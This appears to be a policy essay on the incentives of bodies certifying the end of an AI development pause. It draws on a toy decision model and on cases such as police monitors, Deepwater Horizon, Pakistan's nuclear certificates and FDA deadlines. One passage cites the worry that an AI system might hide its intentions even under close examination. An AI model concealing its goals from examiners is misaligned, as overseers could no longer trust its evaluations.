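The public could correct for a body's bias if it knew the direction. If declaring the work finished would end the body's funding, that declaration would be more believable than a request for another year. But correcting for bias becomes difficult when the same body also faces pressure to finish early, because the public would need to know which motive was stronger.

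### A simple model of the decision

The following model shows how these motives could combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that the exit conditions hold. If they do, lifting the pause brings society a gain of V, and if they don't, it brings a loss of L. Keeping the pause counts as zero. The expected value of lifting it is pV − (1 − p)L, so society should release when

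p ≥ L / (L + V).

Suppose a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (V = 1 and L = 9). Society should then release when the chance that the conditions hold is at least 0.90.

The body that certifies sees only part of these consequences. It receives a share c of the gain as credit and a share b of the loss as blame. If it certifies, it also loses R, the value to it of the budget it gives up. If it refuses, it suffers Q, the cost of pressure from companies and politicians. Certifying is therefore worth pcV − (1 − p)bL − R to the body, and refusing is worth −Q. It certifies when

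p ≥ (bL + R − Q) / (bL + cV).

If the body receives a tenth of both the credit and the blame (b = c = 0.1) and has no other motives, its threshold is also 0.90. With these shares, the threshold rises by the value of R and falls by the value of Q.

| Body's motives | c | R | Q | Certifies when p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and blame only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Small budget loss | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
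| Pressure to finish | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Small budget loss and pressure | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Larger budget loss | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.05, so never |
| Blame without credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00, so only at certainty |

When both motives are present, the budget loss partly offsets the pressure. Guaranteeing the body's funding but leaving the pressure in place would lower its threshold from 0.65 to 0.60, further from the correct 0.90. The expected loss to society from the worst release the body would accept would rise from 2.5 to 3. Removing the budget motive helps only if it is the stronger of the two, or if somebody also deals with the pressure.

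The effect of R and Q also depends on the body's share of the credit and blame for the outcome. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, a budget loss of 0.05 would be enough to stop the body from ever certifying. Pressure would also have ten times the effect. Having little at stake in the outcome therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality, because small private concerns can dominate an organisation's decision.

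Blame can prolong a pause even when the body has no budget to protect. With no credit for a successful release, the body gains nothing by taking any risk, so it waits for a certainty it will never have. A little credit doesn't change this much. If c were 0.02, the threshold would still be about 0.98. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would review whether an official disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, so that the official need not be blamed for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

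The correct threshold depends on values. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a simple case in which people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.03 in the terms used here. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation and later presents models in which waiting can be the better choice. Someone who counted future generations might put L at 99 times V, which gives a threshold of 0.99. The deciding authority has to say what the right threshold is before anyone can accuse the body of using a biased one.

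### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the choice is to release now or never, although a body that refuses today may know more next year. Suppose p is 0.92 and one more test would establish for certain whether the conditions hold. Releasing immediately has an expected value of 0.20. Testing first and releasing only after a good result has an expected value of 0.92, minus any value lost through delay. The body should therefore wait unless the delay reduces the value by more than 0.72, even though p is already above 0.90.

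In Carpenter's model of drug approval, a sensible regulator doesn't approve a drug as soon as the benefits appear to exceed the danger, because further trials may still change its mind. As its uncertainty shrinks, waiting becomes less valuable and it accepts a higher estimate of danger. Some drugs are never approved, even though the regulator in the model has no power to reject them. Carpenter also shows that a neutral regulator can approve large companies' drugs faster because it knows those companies better. Researchers who take such patterns as proof of capture may therefore be wrong, and a long pause is equally weak evidence that a preparation body is protecting its budget. It is more useful to check whether the body is still running tests that could change its verdict.

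When a body decides repeatedly, its reputation matters more, but companies and certifiers have longer to exchange favours, which is why Tirole expects organisations to keep some of these relationships short. The pressure may also grow. Suppose a body with a budget loss of 0.05 faces no pressure in the first year, and the pressure then rises by 0.05 each year. If it treated each year as a separate decision, it would require a p of 0.95 in the first year, 0.90 in the second and 0.60 by the eighth. The same body could be too strict at first and too lenient later.

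Finally, the model leaves out staff who believe in the mission. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that some bias can make an agency more effective when its staff work hard because they care about the job. The best staff may be more sympathetic than the public to the people they deal with at some agencies, and more hostile at others. A certifier might benefit from examiners who distrust AI companies and enjoy finding faults. But Prendergast also finds that the people who choose to join an agency may not have the bias that would help it. A preparation body would probably attract people who think preparation is very important, and they might sincerely rate both the danger and the amount of work left higher than other experts would.

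Such beliefs could prolong a pause without any financial motive. Bostrom describes a case where the people who control the timing are always healthy and not very old, so each group has its own reasons to prefer waiting. When one group's chosen date arrives, another group may have replaced it and may choose to wait again. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing. Guaranteeing its staff's salaries would not change their preference for waiting.

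## Do funded bodies prolong their own task?

Suppose a preparation body asks for two more years, and then two more. Its staff may be protecting their budget, or they may fear blame if a release goes badly. They may believe the exit conditions don't hold yet. Or they may belong to a movement that opposes advanced AI and would want to wait regardless of the test results. These motives call for different remedies, even though the request looks the same in every case.

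One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would change the body's verdict. If the motive is money, guaranteed funding after the pause should make staff readier to certify. If it is fear of blame, they should become readier when a legislature formally takes responsibility for the decision. Cautious staff should respond to new evidence and be able to say in advance what would satisfy them. Loyalty to a cause is the hardest to detect, because a committed opponent can always think of another test. It would be a warning sign if requirements grew each time researchers met them, although requirements also grow when researchers discover new problems. Most people probably have a mix of these motives, but most of the research has been about money.

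### Do officials want bigger budgets?

Niskanen's theory that agencies try to maximise their budgets has done poorly in most tests. It predicts that when a public service becomes cheaper to provide, the agency will expand it so much that total spending rises. It also predicts how an agency's hiring responds to wages. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, compared these predictions with existing research on government and found no support for either. Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, collected appraisals of the theory's first two decades. The Monkey Cage calls the results from those years mixed, partly because they depend on what researchers assume about how closely politicians supervise an agency. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006) describes most tests as demonstrating the theory's "limited validity".

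Niskanen revised the theory in 1975. In the new version, officials care about the gap between their budget and the minimum cost of the work. Civil service rules stop them from pocketing the difference, so they take it in other ways, such as not pushing their staff very hard. This version fits a preparation body better, because its managers might prefer to spend five years on three years' work even if they don't want a larger institute.

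Survey evidence on officials is mixed. The political scientist Julie Dolan compared the spending preferences of senior US civil servants and the public in 1996 and 1997. As Government Executive (2002) reported, 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, the federal pension scheme, against fewer than 10% of the officials. Officials favoured more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Health department officials wanted less than the public did for health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their own department handled. Dolan acknowledged that this might be because officials knew more about what the government already spent.

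The heads of American state agencies were keener on growth. In 1964, 62% wanted both their own agency and the state budget to grow, and in 1998, 56% did, according to McCaskill, Kiel and colleagues (2018) in *Successful Resource Seeking Strategies*. But Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys from 1964 to 1998 and found that a substantial share of agency heads wanted no expansion. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analysed the views of about 9,500 state administrators between 1974 and 2008 and found that governors, client groups, budget rules and the state of public finances all influenced which of them wanted no growth. The way a legislature funds a body may therefore affect what its managers want.

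These results are less reassuring for a pause than they look. Officials' survey answers may differ from their requests to a legislature. Most of them presumably also ran permanent agencies, so they were answering about growth rather than survival. A preparation body whose funding stops with the pause faces closure, and people who don't care about a bigger budget may care a great deal about keeping the one they have.

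In 1991 the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed an alternative to Niskanen's budget-maximising model. He argued that senior officials want interesting, high-status work, especially advising ministers on policy, and will give up money and routine management to get it. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested this on the agencies that British governments created from 1988 to run public services, using interviews with 77 retired and serving senior officials. Contrary to the model, politicians had driven the change, some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials ended up doing more of it. Marsh and colleagues still considered Dunleavy's model an advance on Niskanen's. If it is even partly right, guaranteeing a preparation body's money would not remove its officials' incentive to prolong the pause. Advising heads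 of government on whether to resume building superintelligence would be among the most interesting work an official could do, and much of it would stop once building resumed.

### How often public agencies close

Officials who want their agency to survive may not succeed. For years, the standard evidence came from Herbert Kaufman, who compared the US agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. His comparison covered 421 agencies. Only 27 had closed, about 15% of those that existed in 1923.

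Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this method misses every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be more likely to close. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 (59%) had closed by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%.

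In Lewis's statistical model, an agency meant to be temporary was about 3.7 times as likely to close in any given year as a similar permanent one. For example, the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress set up in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks, closed at the end of 1995, a year ahead of the original schedule.

This is good evidence that a public body can't easily prevent its own closure. It is weaker evidence about whether bodies try to stay open, and it doesn't show that agencies close because they have finished their work. An agency's risk of closing was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other. A preparation body could therefore close after an election, before the exit conditions are met. A statute would give it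 some protection, since agencies created by Congress were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

Governments can also close an agency and transfer its work to another body. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining functions. A pause's restrictions could similarly outlast several preparation bodies.

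### Police monitors and the end of their work

The monitors of American police departments come closer to the arrangement that worries critics, because they help decide when their own paid work ends. When a city settles a case about police abuse, it often agrees to reforms in a consent decree, which a federal judge enforces. An outside monitor tells the judge whether the police have complied, and the city pays the monitor for as long as the decree lasts.

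In some cities, a team of experts monitoring police reform makes as much as $100,000 a month, according to the Police Executive Research Forum (2021), a policy group. The group's director, Chuck Wexler, complained in *U.S. government increases oversight of police-reform monitors* that there was "no incentive for them to end".

Oakland, California, had the longest such oversight in US history. It arose from a lawsuit by private plaintiffs, according to the City of Oakland's *Police Conduct Report and Reforms (2003)*, so the settlement was not a Justice Department decree, but the monitor's role was similar. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the oversight to last five years at most. It lasted 23 and cost roughly $1 million a year, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*.

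Other facts fit badly with a budget motive, although such a motive would produce this result. The police kept having new scandals. The first monitoring team left in January 2010, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Independent Monitor Report (2010-2025)*, and oversight continued for another 16 years under its successor, so reluctance to finish would have to explain the conduct of two separate teams. The judge also made the mistake of moving to end oversight too soon. In 2022 he let the department begin a final year of probation, then extended it after a report showed that the department had mishandled two misconduct cases. He later admitted that he had "jumped the gun", according to *Calif. Police Agency Nears End of Decades-Long Reform Oversight*.

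In May 2026 the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported that the department had complied with all 51 reforms for the first time, although this put his own contract at risk. AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026) describes what followed. In September, Warshaw reported that the police were again completing fewer than 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. This finding could have helped him keep the job, but the police chief agreed that the department had slipped. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight. The judge ended it anyway, saying that the court should "get out of the way". Because the judge made the decision, Warshaw could not extend his own work just by reporting a failure.

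Los Angeles agreed to a five-year consent decree to reform its police in 2001 and hired the investigations firm Kroll as monitor for about $11 million. In 2006 the judge extended the decree by three years because the police had not finished the reforms. He ended it in 2009, leaving a few matters to a transition agreement. A Harvard study from that year found that under the decree, residents became more satisfied with the police, officers used serious force less often, and serious crime fell. The extension gave the monitor more work, but the city may well have benefited too.

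The Harvard study appears in the Department of Justice's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021), which followed more than 50 meetings with monitors, police chiefs, campaigners and others. Many participants wanted the department to dispel the perception that monitoring was becoming a "cottage industry". The department decided that future decrees should cap monitors' annual fees, and suggested letting judges adjust the cap as a city made progress. It also wanted monitors to publish their bills and serve fixed terms, and a judge would assess their work after two or three years before deciding whether to reappoint them. No one could lead more than one monitoring team at a time. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Announces New Rules for Federal Monitors of Governmental Entities* adds that a court should hold a hearing within five years on whether to end the monitoring.

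An annual cap limits what a monitor gains from each extra year, but not the number of years. A single fee for the whole job would remove the reward for delay but tempt the monitor to finish too soon. The hearing is more useful against delay, because it puts the question before a judge even if the monitor never raises it.

The reforms have had little chance to work because they apply only to new decrees, and there have been few. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department moved to abandon the decrees it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville, which no judge had yet approved. Later that year, judges ended oversight in Seattle after 13 years and in New Orleans after 12. As with Lewis's agencies, new monitoring stopped more because the government changed than because of any finding that the police had reformed.

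### A charity that survived its own success

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It collected small donations from millions of people to care for patients and pay for research. A vaccine could remove the reason to donate, so managers who cared only about income would have dreaded one.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis hurried towards a polio vaccine, even though success would largely finish its original task. It funded Jonas Salk's research and then, in 1954, a trial involving about 1.8 million children. Its president, Basil O'Connor, committed $9 million to buying the vaccine before anyone knew the results. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan evaluated the trial and announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked. Reported polio cases in the United States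 fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. The foundation, which still exists, took on birth defects as its main new cause in 1958 and later added premature birth.

Managers can evidently want their organisation to survive without wanting the problem it works on to continue. But the foundation had advantages that a preparation body might lack. Success brought it enormous public credit, and its staff could not have hidden a success for long because anyone could count polio cases. It could use its local branches and fundraising skills against another disease, and no law tied its income to polio. The foundation is also a single, famous case, and a charity that quietly dragged out its work would be much harder to find.

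Lawmakers could still copy part of the arrangement by promising a preparation body another task after the pause. The new task would have to be about as attractive as the old one, but not so well funded that the body would gain by finishing early.

### Do temporary bans become permanent?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that moratoria, whoever runs them, tend either to end quickly or to turn into indefinite bans. Barnett's examples of short ones were the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and the Food and Drug Administration's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. The lasting ones were the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made law in 1963, and various bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Barnett also cited Germany's three-month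 nuclear power moratorium of 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance of something similar for AI, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His reason, which had little to do with anyone's budget, was that nobody could prove an AI system safe if it might hide its intentions even under close examination. A law that demanded proof would therefore keep the pause going for decades.

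Some of these examples don't fit the argument well. The gain-of-function pause lasted three years, which is short only compared with a permanent ban. The 2013 action on genetic screening mainly targeted one company, 23andMe. The nuclear test moratorium broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States soon followed, and both tested heavily before agreeing to the 1963 ban. A moratorium can therefore collapse without being lifted or made permanent, and an AI pause between rival states could easily collapse too.

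Germany's case supports Barnett's argument better, since the reactors it shut in 2011 never reopened. But Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and had extended the plants' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident. The bans on cloning and inherited gene editing rest partly on moral objections that no safety research would remove. Among cases Barnett didn't list, the whaling moratorium of the 1980s is still in force. Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops is an intermediate case, because parliament keeps extending it for a few years at a time.

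A handful of examples chosen by one writer can't establish how often moratoria last, but they do show that a temporary ban can become very hard to lift. No funded body seems to have kept any of the lasting bans going to protect its income, and voters, governments and moral opposition mattered more.

Barnett's critics in the debate doubted that an AI pause could last. Astral Codex Ten reported that Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. His doubt is reasonable, but people may never reach that agreement during a pause. Alexander expected enforcement to fail once people could train advanced AI on a laptop. Starting from a forecast of transformative AI in 2040, he couldn't get past 2070 even by assuming drastic limits on computing power. But he noted that people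 a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could effectively ban building houses. If Alexander is right about laptops, the pause would end because governments could no longer enforce it, whether or not anyone had made AI safe.

### Who else might want a longer AI pause

An AI safety researcher who loses a public job can often earn more at an AI company. This weakens the budget motive for researchers, at least while companies are hiring during a pause. Inspectors and administrators get fewer such offers, and the managers who sign the body's verdict may too. Researchers who stay for years despite higher salaries elsewhere are likely to be the strongest believers in preparation, and some may be what Niskanen called zealots.

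Companies with the best models might also want a longer pause. Under either MIRI's draft agreement or the temporary US ban, a company in the lead could keep selling its product without having to build a better one.

A leading AI company has the most interest in a longer pause while its lead is safe, and a cap that lets rivals catch up weakens that interest. To use invented numbers, suppose the company earns an extra $5 billion a year from having the best model and spends $10 billion a year on training to stay ahead. A freeze lets it keep the $5 billion and save the $10 billion, so it should want the freeze to continue unless it expects stronger models to bring in more than another $10 billion a year. If the cap lets rivals catch up, the company loses the extra $5 billion. If it thinks it could regain its lead, and with it the $5 billion, it should then want to resume once it expects stronger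 models to bring in more than another $5 billion a year.

Companies that spend heavily on training presumably expect large returns from stronger models, so most would probably rather resume training. The pacing Amodei supports might protect a lead while sacrificing less than a pause would, although that doesn't make his safety arguments insincere.

If a leading AI company wanted an extension, it could make the case without citing its profits, by endorsing the warnings of people who sincerely oppose superintelligence and paying for research into the remaining dangers. A preparation body that wanted more time would then have a wealthy ally, even if its own staff had nothing to gain. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed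 their legal competition.

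## Certifying early under industry and political pressure

A certifier who yields to the companies and politicians that want an AI pause to end will declare the exit conditions met too soon. A certificate is dated, so anyone can later compare it with what officials knew that day. American officials have made comparable findings about oil drilling, Pakistan's nuclear programme and new medicines, and in each case somebody powerful wanted a favourable finding.

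### Deepwater drilling in 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from BP's Macondo well for almost three months. The US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling in May, but a federal judge blocked the suspension in June. On 12 July Salazar issued a second suspension that would run until 30 November.

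Salazar gave his reasons in the Interior Department's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). He wanted time to make rigs safer and find better ways to contain a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas. He also doubted that anyone could clean up a second spill while so many crews were busy with BP's. He would lift the suspension early if the drilling regulator assured him that these problems no longer existed, or that progress on them had left "an acceptable margin of safety". He didn't define that margin. He had considered setting criteria for restarting some lower-risk wells, but decided that too many questions were still open.

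The regulator was the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), part of Salazar's own department. Its new director, Michael Bromwich, held eight public forums, heard from 61 experts and delivered his report on 1 October, a month before the deadline. He recommended lifting the suspension completely. In a speech BOEMRE published later that month, he explained that the industry had developed new containment equipment, plugging the Macondo well had freed clean-up resources, and tougher safety rules were in force. Salazar accepted the recommendation on 12 October, seven weeks before the suspension would have expired.

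Salazar lifted the deepwater drilling moratorium "under heavy pressure from the oil industry and Gulf states", Daly (2010) reported for the Associated Press in *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf*. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and a federal report estimated that the suspension had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the region. Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, was blocking a Democratic president's choice of budget director in protest, and continued to do so after Salazar's announcement. Environmental campaigners opposed lifting the moratorium. In NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), Peter Lehner of the Natural Resources Defense Council called the decision premature because nobody had yet established what caused the accident.

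Containment was the weakest part of the case for lifting the suspension. In the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar found that the threats had fallen far enough for drilling to resume, but added that government and industry "must do additional work" on containing blowouts. Four large oil companies had promised in July to build a containment system. The company they set up to run it, the Marine Well Containment Company (2011), dates its creation to 10 December, two months after Salazar lifted the suspension. Its interim system was ready on 17 February 2011. According to Dittrick (2011), in *MWCC tests interim deepwater containment system*, the equipment could handle 60,000 barrels of liquid a day but might take two to three weeks to deploy in full. The company expected to finish a larger version in 2012.

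The Gulf had some protection in the meantime, because BP had agreed to share the equipment it developed at Macondo. But even the oil industry treated the February test as the point when it became ready. In *Industry meets final requirement for drilling to resume* (2011), Jack Gerard, who led the industry's main trade association, announced that companies had met the "final requirement" for returning to work.

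Companies still couldn't drill after Salazar lifted the suspension, which weakens the case that these dates show a false release. When he lifted it, he also ordered BOEMRE to approve no deepwater well until its operator had shown that containment equipment would be available promptly. The operator's chief executive had to certify that the company was following the rules. Bromwich had said the first new permits would come by the end of 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. BOEMRE issued the first on 28 February 2011, to Noble Energy, after checking the containment equipment against the characteristics of that well (BOEMRE, 2011). By 8 April, it had approved ten wells.

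Companies complained that the ban had continued in practice. Todd Hornbeck, whose firm had sued over the original suspension, predicted a "de facto moratorium" on the day Salazar lifted the official one. In February a federal judge, Martin Feldman, gave the government 30 days to decide on five permit applications. They had been pending for four to nine months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge to Salazar* (2011), whereas BOEMRE's predecessor had taken two weeks on average before the accident. The legal scholar Holly Doremus thought Salazar should have kept the moratorium until his department had its rules in order. Doremus argued in *Judge Feldman is Still Mad* that the department was badly placed to tell a court it wasn't ready to handle permits after announcing that it was.

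The case is weaker evidence of bias than its timing suggests. Salazar had written in July that it might be unnecessary to wait for the full containment system, and that he wanted to see workable plans. He applied roughly the same standard in October, so he doesn't seem to have lowered it as the elections approached. But his finding was generous, since it relied partly on equipment that companies had only promised. BOEMRE was also still leasing the seabed to the oil companies it regulated. Bromwich himself said that combining such functions had increased the risk of a "pro-development bias", and he was separating them at the time.

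The schedule may have mattered as much as the lobbying. Salazar had chosen 30 November to allow time for investigations, new rules and the end of the hurricane season, rather than basing it on how long companies would need to build containment equipment. The interim system missed that date by eleven weeks. Once a pause has a published end date, businesses and workers plan around it, and officials are tempted to count promised work as done. In the Gulf, permits for individual wells made up for this by giving officials a second chance to check whether the promised safeguards existed. Nobody would have that chance if companies could resume training AI as soon as a general certificate was issued.

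### Ten months at a time: Pakistan's nuclear certificates

In the Gulf, the pressure came from people who wanted drilling to resume. A government can also certify too readily because a different policy depends on the answer. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, the United States could give aid to Pakistan only if the president certified, in each budget year, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. But the United States was sending support through Pakistan to the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The same law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2375*, describes the purpose of security aid as helping Pakistan deal with the Soviet presence there.

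American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1982 an envoy told the country's ruler, General Zia, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In August 1987 a senior State Department official told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium to above 90%, a level suitable for weapons, although Zia had promised President Reagan to stay below 5%. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes the record of that meeting.

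That November, Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, asked Reagan to delay the next certificate to keep pressure on Pakistan. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, wanted Reagan to sign at once. Reagan signed on 17 December, which secured the aid until the budget year ended, less than ten months later.

His statement may still have been true, because a country can have weapons-grade uranium without having built a bomb, and Congress had asked only about the bomb. The claim that aid would reduce the risk was harder to defend, because Pakistan had kept enriching uranium while receiving it. But the claim was a forecast, so nobody could disprove it when he made it. Bush (1989) repeated both statements on 5 October 1989 in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*.

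In 1990 President Bush refused to certify. By then the CIA had concluded that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, warned that Bush could not certify unless Pakistan melted the cores down. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a summary of a British government file, records Pakistan's answer that domestic politics made this impossible. The aid stopped that October. Senator Larry Pressler noted in the Congressional Record (1995) that 28 fighter aircraft Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered.

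The new intelligence explains the refusal at least as well as the common view that Washington stopped overlooking the bomb once it no longer needed Pakistan. A finished core is much closer to a bomb than enriched uranium is. The common view also fits the dates only loosely, because Bush signed a certificate nearly eight months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

The officials' arguments are better evidence of bias. In July 1987 the State Department prepared to tell Congress that a hasty reaction to Pakistan's purchasing could weaken Reagan's hand in talks with the Soviet Union. That was a serious reason to continue the aid, but it had no bearing on what Pakistan possessed. A nuclear historian writing in Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017) goes further and says Washington led Pakistan to believe that the certificates would continue for as long as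 the aid package did. If so, the government had committed to issuing certificates before it saw the evidence.

Reagan was more candid under another law from 1985, the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to countries that illegally sought American materials for nuclear weapons. On the day he signed the Pressler certificate, a jury convicted Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national who had tried to buy special steel and beryllium for the programme. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied, then waived it on security grounds, as it allowed. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver at the time, so a president who wanted to keep the aid had to certify.

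The comparison is imperfect because a jury's verdict is difficult to deny. Still, officials probably find it easier to admit an awkward fact when the admission doesn't settle the policy. A law on an AI pause could similarly let the legislature allow development to resume without a certificate, provided it openly accepted the risk. The certifier would then have less reason to slant the findings. But the legislature might use this power routinely. Representative James Leach warned in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable, and suggested a partial cut in aid instead.

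### Drug approvals before a deadline

A regulator may also hurry to meet a deadline, even if no war or election depends on the decision. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency accepted targets for deciding on most applications, at first within 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at any other time (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires.

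The interval is so wide because withdrawals are rare. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals, cites an American count of 16 withdrawals among 548 new drugs, or 2.9%. With so few cases, moving one or two drugs between the groups can change the result considerably. FDA staff challenged the deadline study's data in a letter to the journal. The researchers corrected the data but stood by their conclusion that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Their original figures are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

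Later studies also link approvals made near deadlines to safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved shortly before a deadline had later safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times cause more adverse effects.

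Drugs approved near the deadline may be riskier because reviewers take longer when the evidence is ambiguous, rather than because the deadline leads them to decide badly. The surges in December are harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason for reviews of ambiguous drugs to finish just before the holidays. Both effects may contribute, and these studies can't show exactly how much each does.

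The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application or asking for more data. But a rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients, while the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to approve. Still, the agency isn't generally lax. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that when the FDA departs from the advice of its outside committees, it is usually more cautious than they are. The deadline effect therefore probably comes from a small number of borderline drugs.

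This trade-off may be acceptable for medicines. If approval near a deadline doubled the chance of withdrawal from 3% to 6%, three more drugs in every hundred would come off the market, but patients would get the other 94 sooner. Doctors can also stop prescribing a dangerous drug, whereas nobody could recall a dangerous AI model after thieves had copied it.

### The pressure on an AI certifier

AI companies have far more money at stake than most firms that apply to a regulator. In early 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at more than $700 billion. These valuations rest mainly on profits that investors expect in later years. If a pause delayed all the profits of a $380 billion company by one year, and its investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about $35 billion in value. The loss would be smaller if the company could keep selling its existing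 models, but it could still be very large.

Political spending costs far less than a delay. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 to influence the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. For the company in the example, spending $125 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a one-year delay by half a percentage point. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

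Some heads of AI companies have supported slower development. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was more reserved, backing independent evaluators but also wanting companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits" of AI.

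A company can support slower development in general much more easily than it can accept an unfavourable verdict on its own model. Around the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing. The company may have had good reasons. But a certifier that needs a company's permission to examine a model has to consider that a reputation for harsh findings could lose it access to the next one. A government body with legal powers would be less vulnerable to companies but more exposed to political pressure, and the White House already has influence over the American testing centre. A voluntary pause may have no outside certifier to pressure, as when OpenAI resumed training after its own pause.

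Competition with China could create pressure to certify early, as the Afghan war did in the 1980s. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American warnings in September as "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down, according to White. An American certifier who found the exit conditions unmet would therefore be told that the finding was giving China the lead. China has shown some concern about AI, since its minister of state security warned in the same month about threats from it and called for more protection. Even so, an American president who wanted to end the pause could easily cite competition with China as a reason.

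The argument may be right. If a Chinese company were about to build a dangerous system anyway, the United States might reasonably accept more risk to stay ahead. But a Chinese lead is not evidence that an American model is safe, just as the war in Afghanistan was not evidence about whether Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. The certifier should therefore leave the Chinese lead for the deciding authority to weigh. That might be difficult in practice, especially if the certifier's staff share the government's fears about China.

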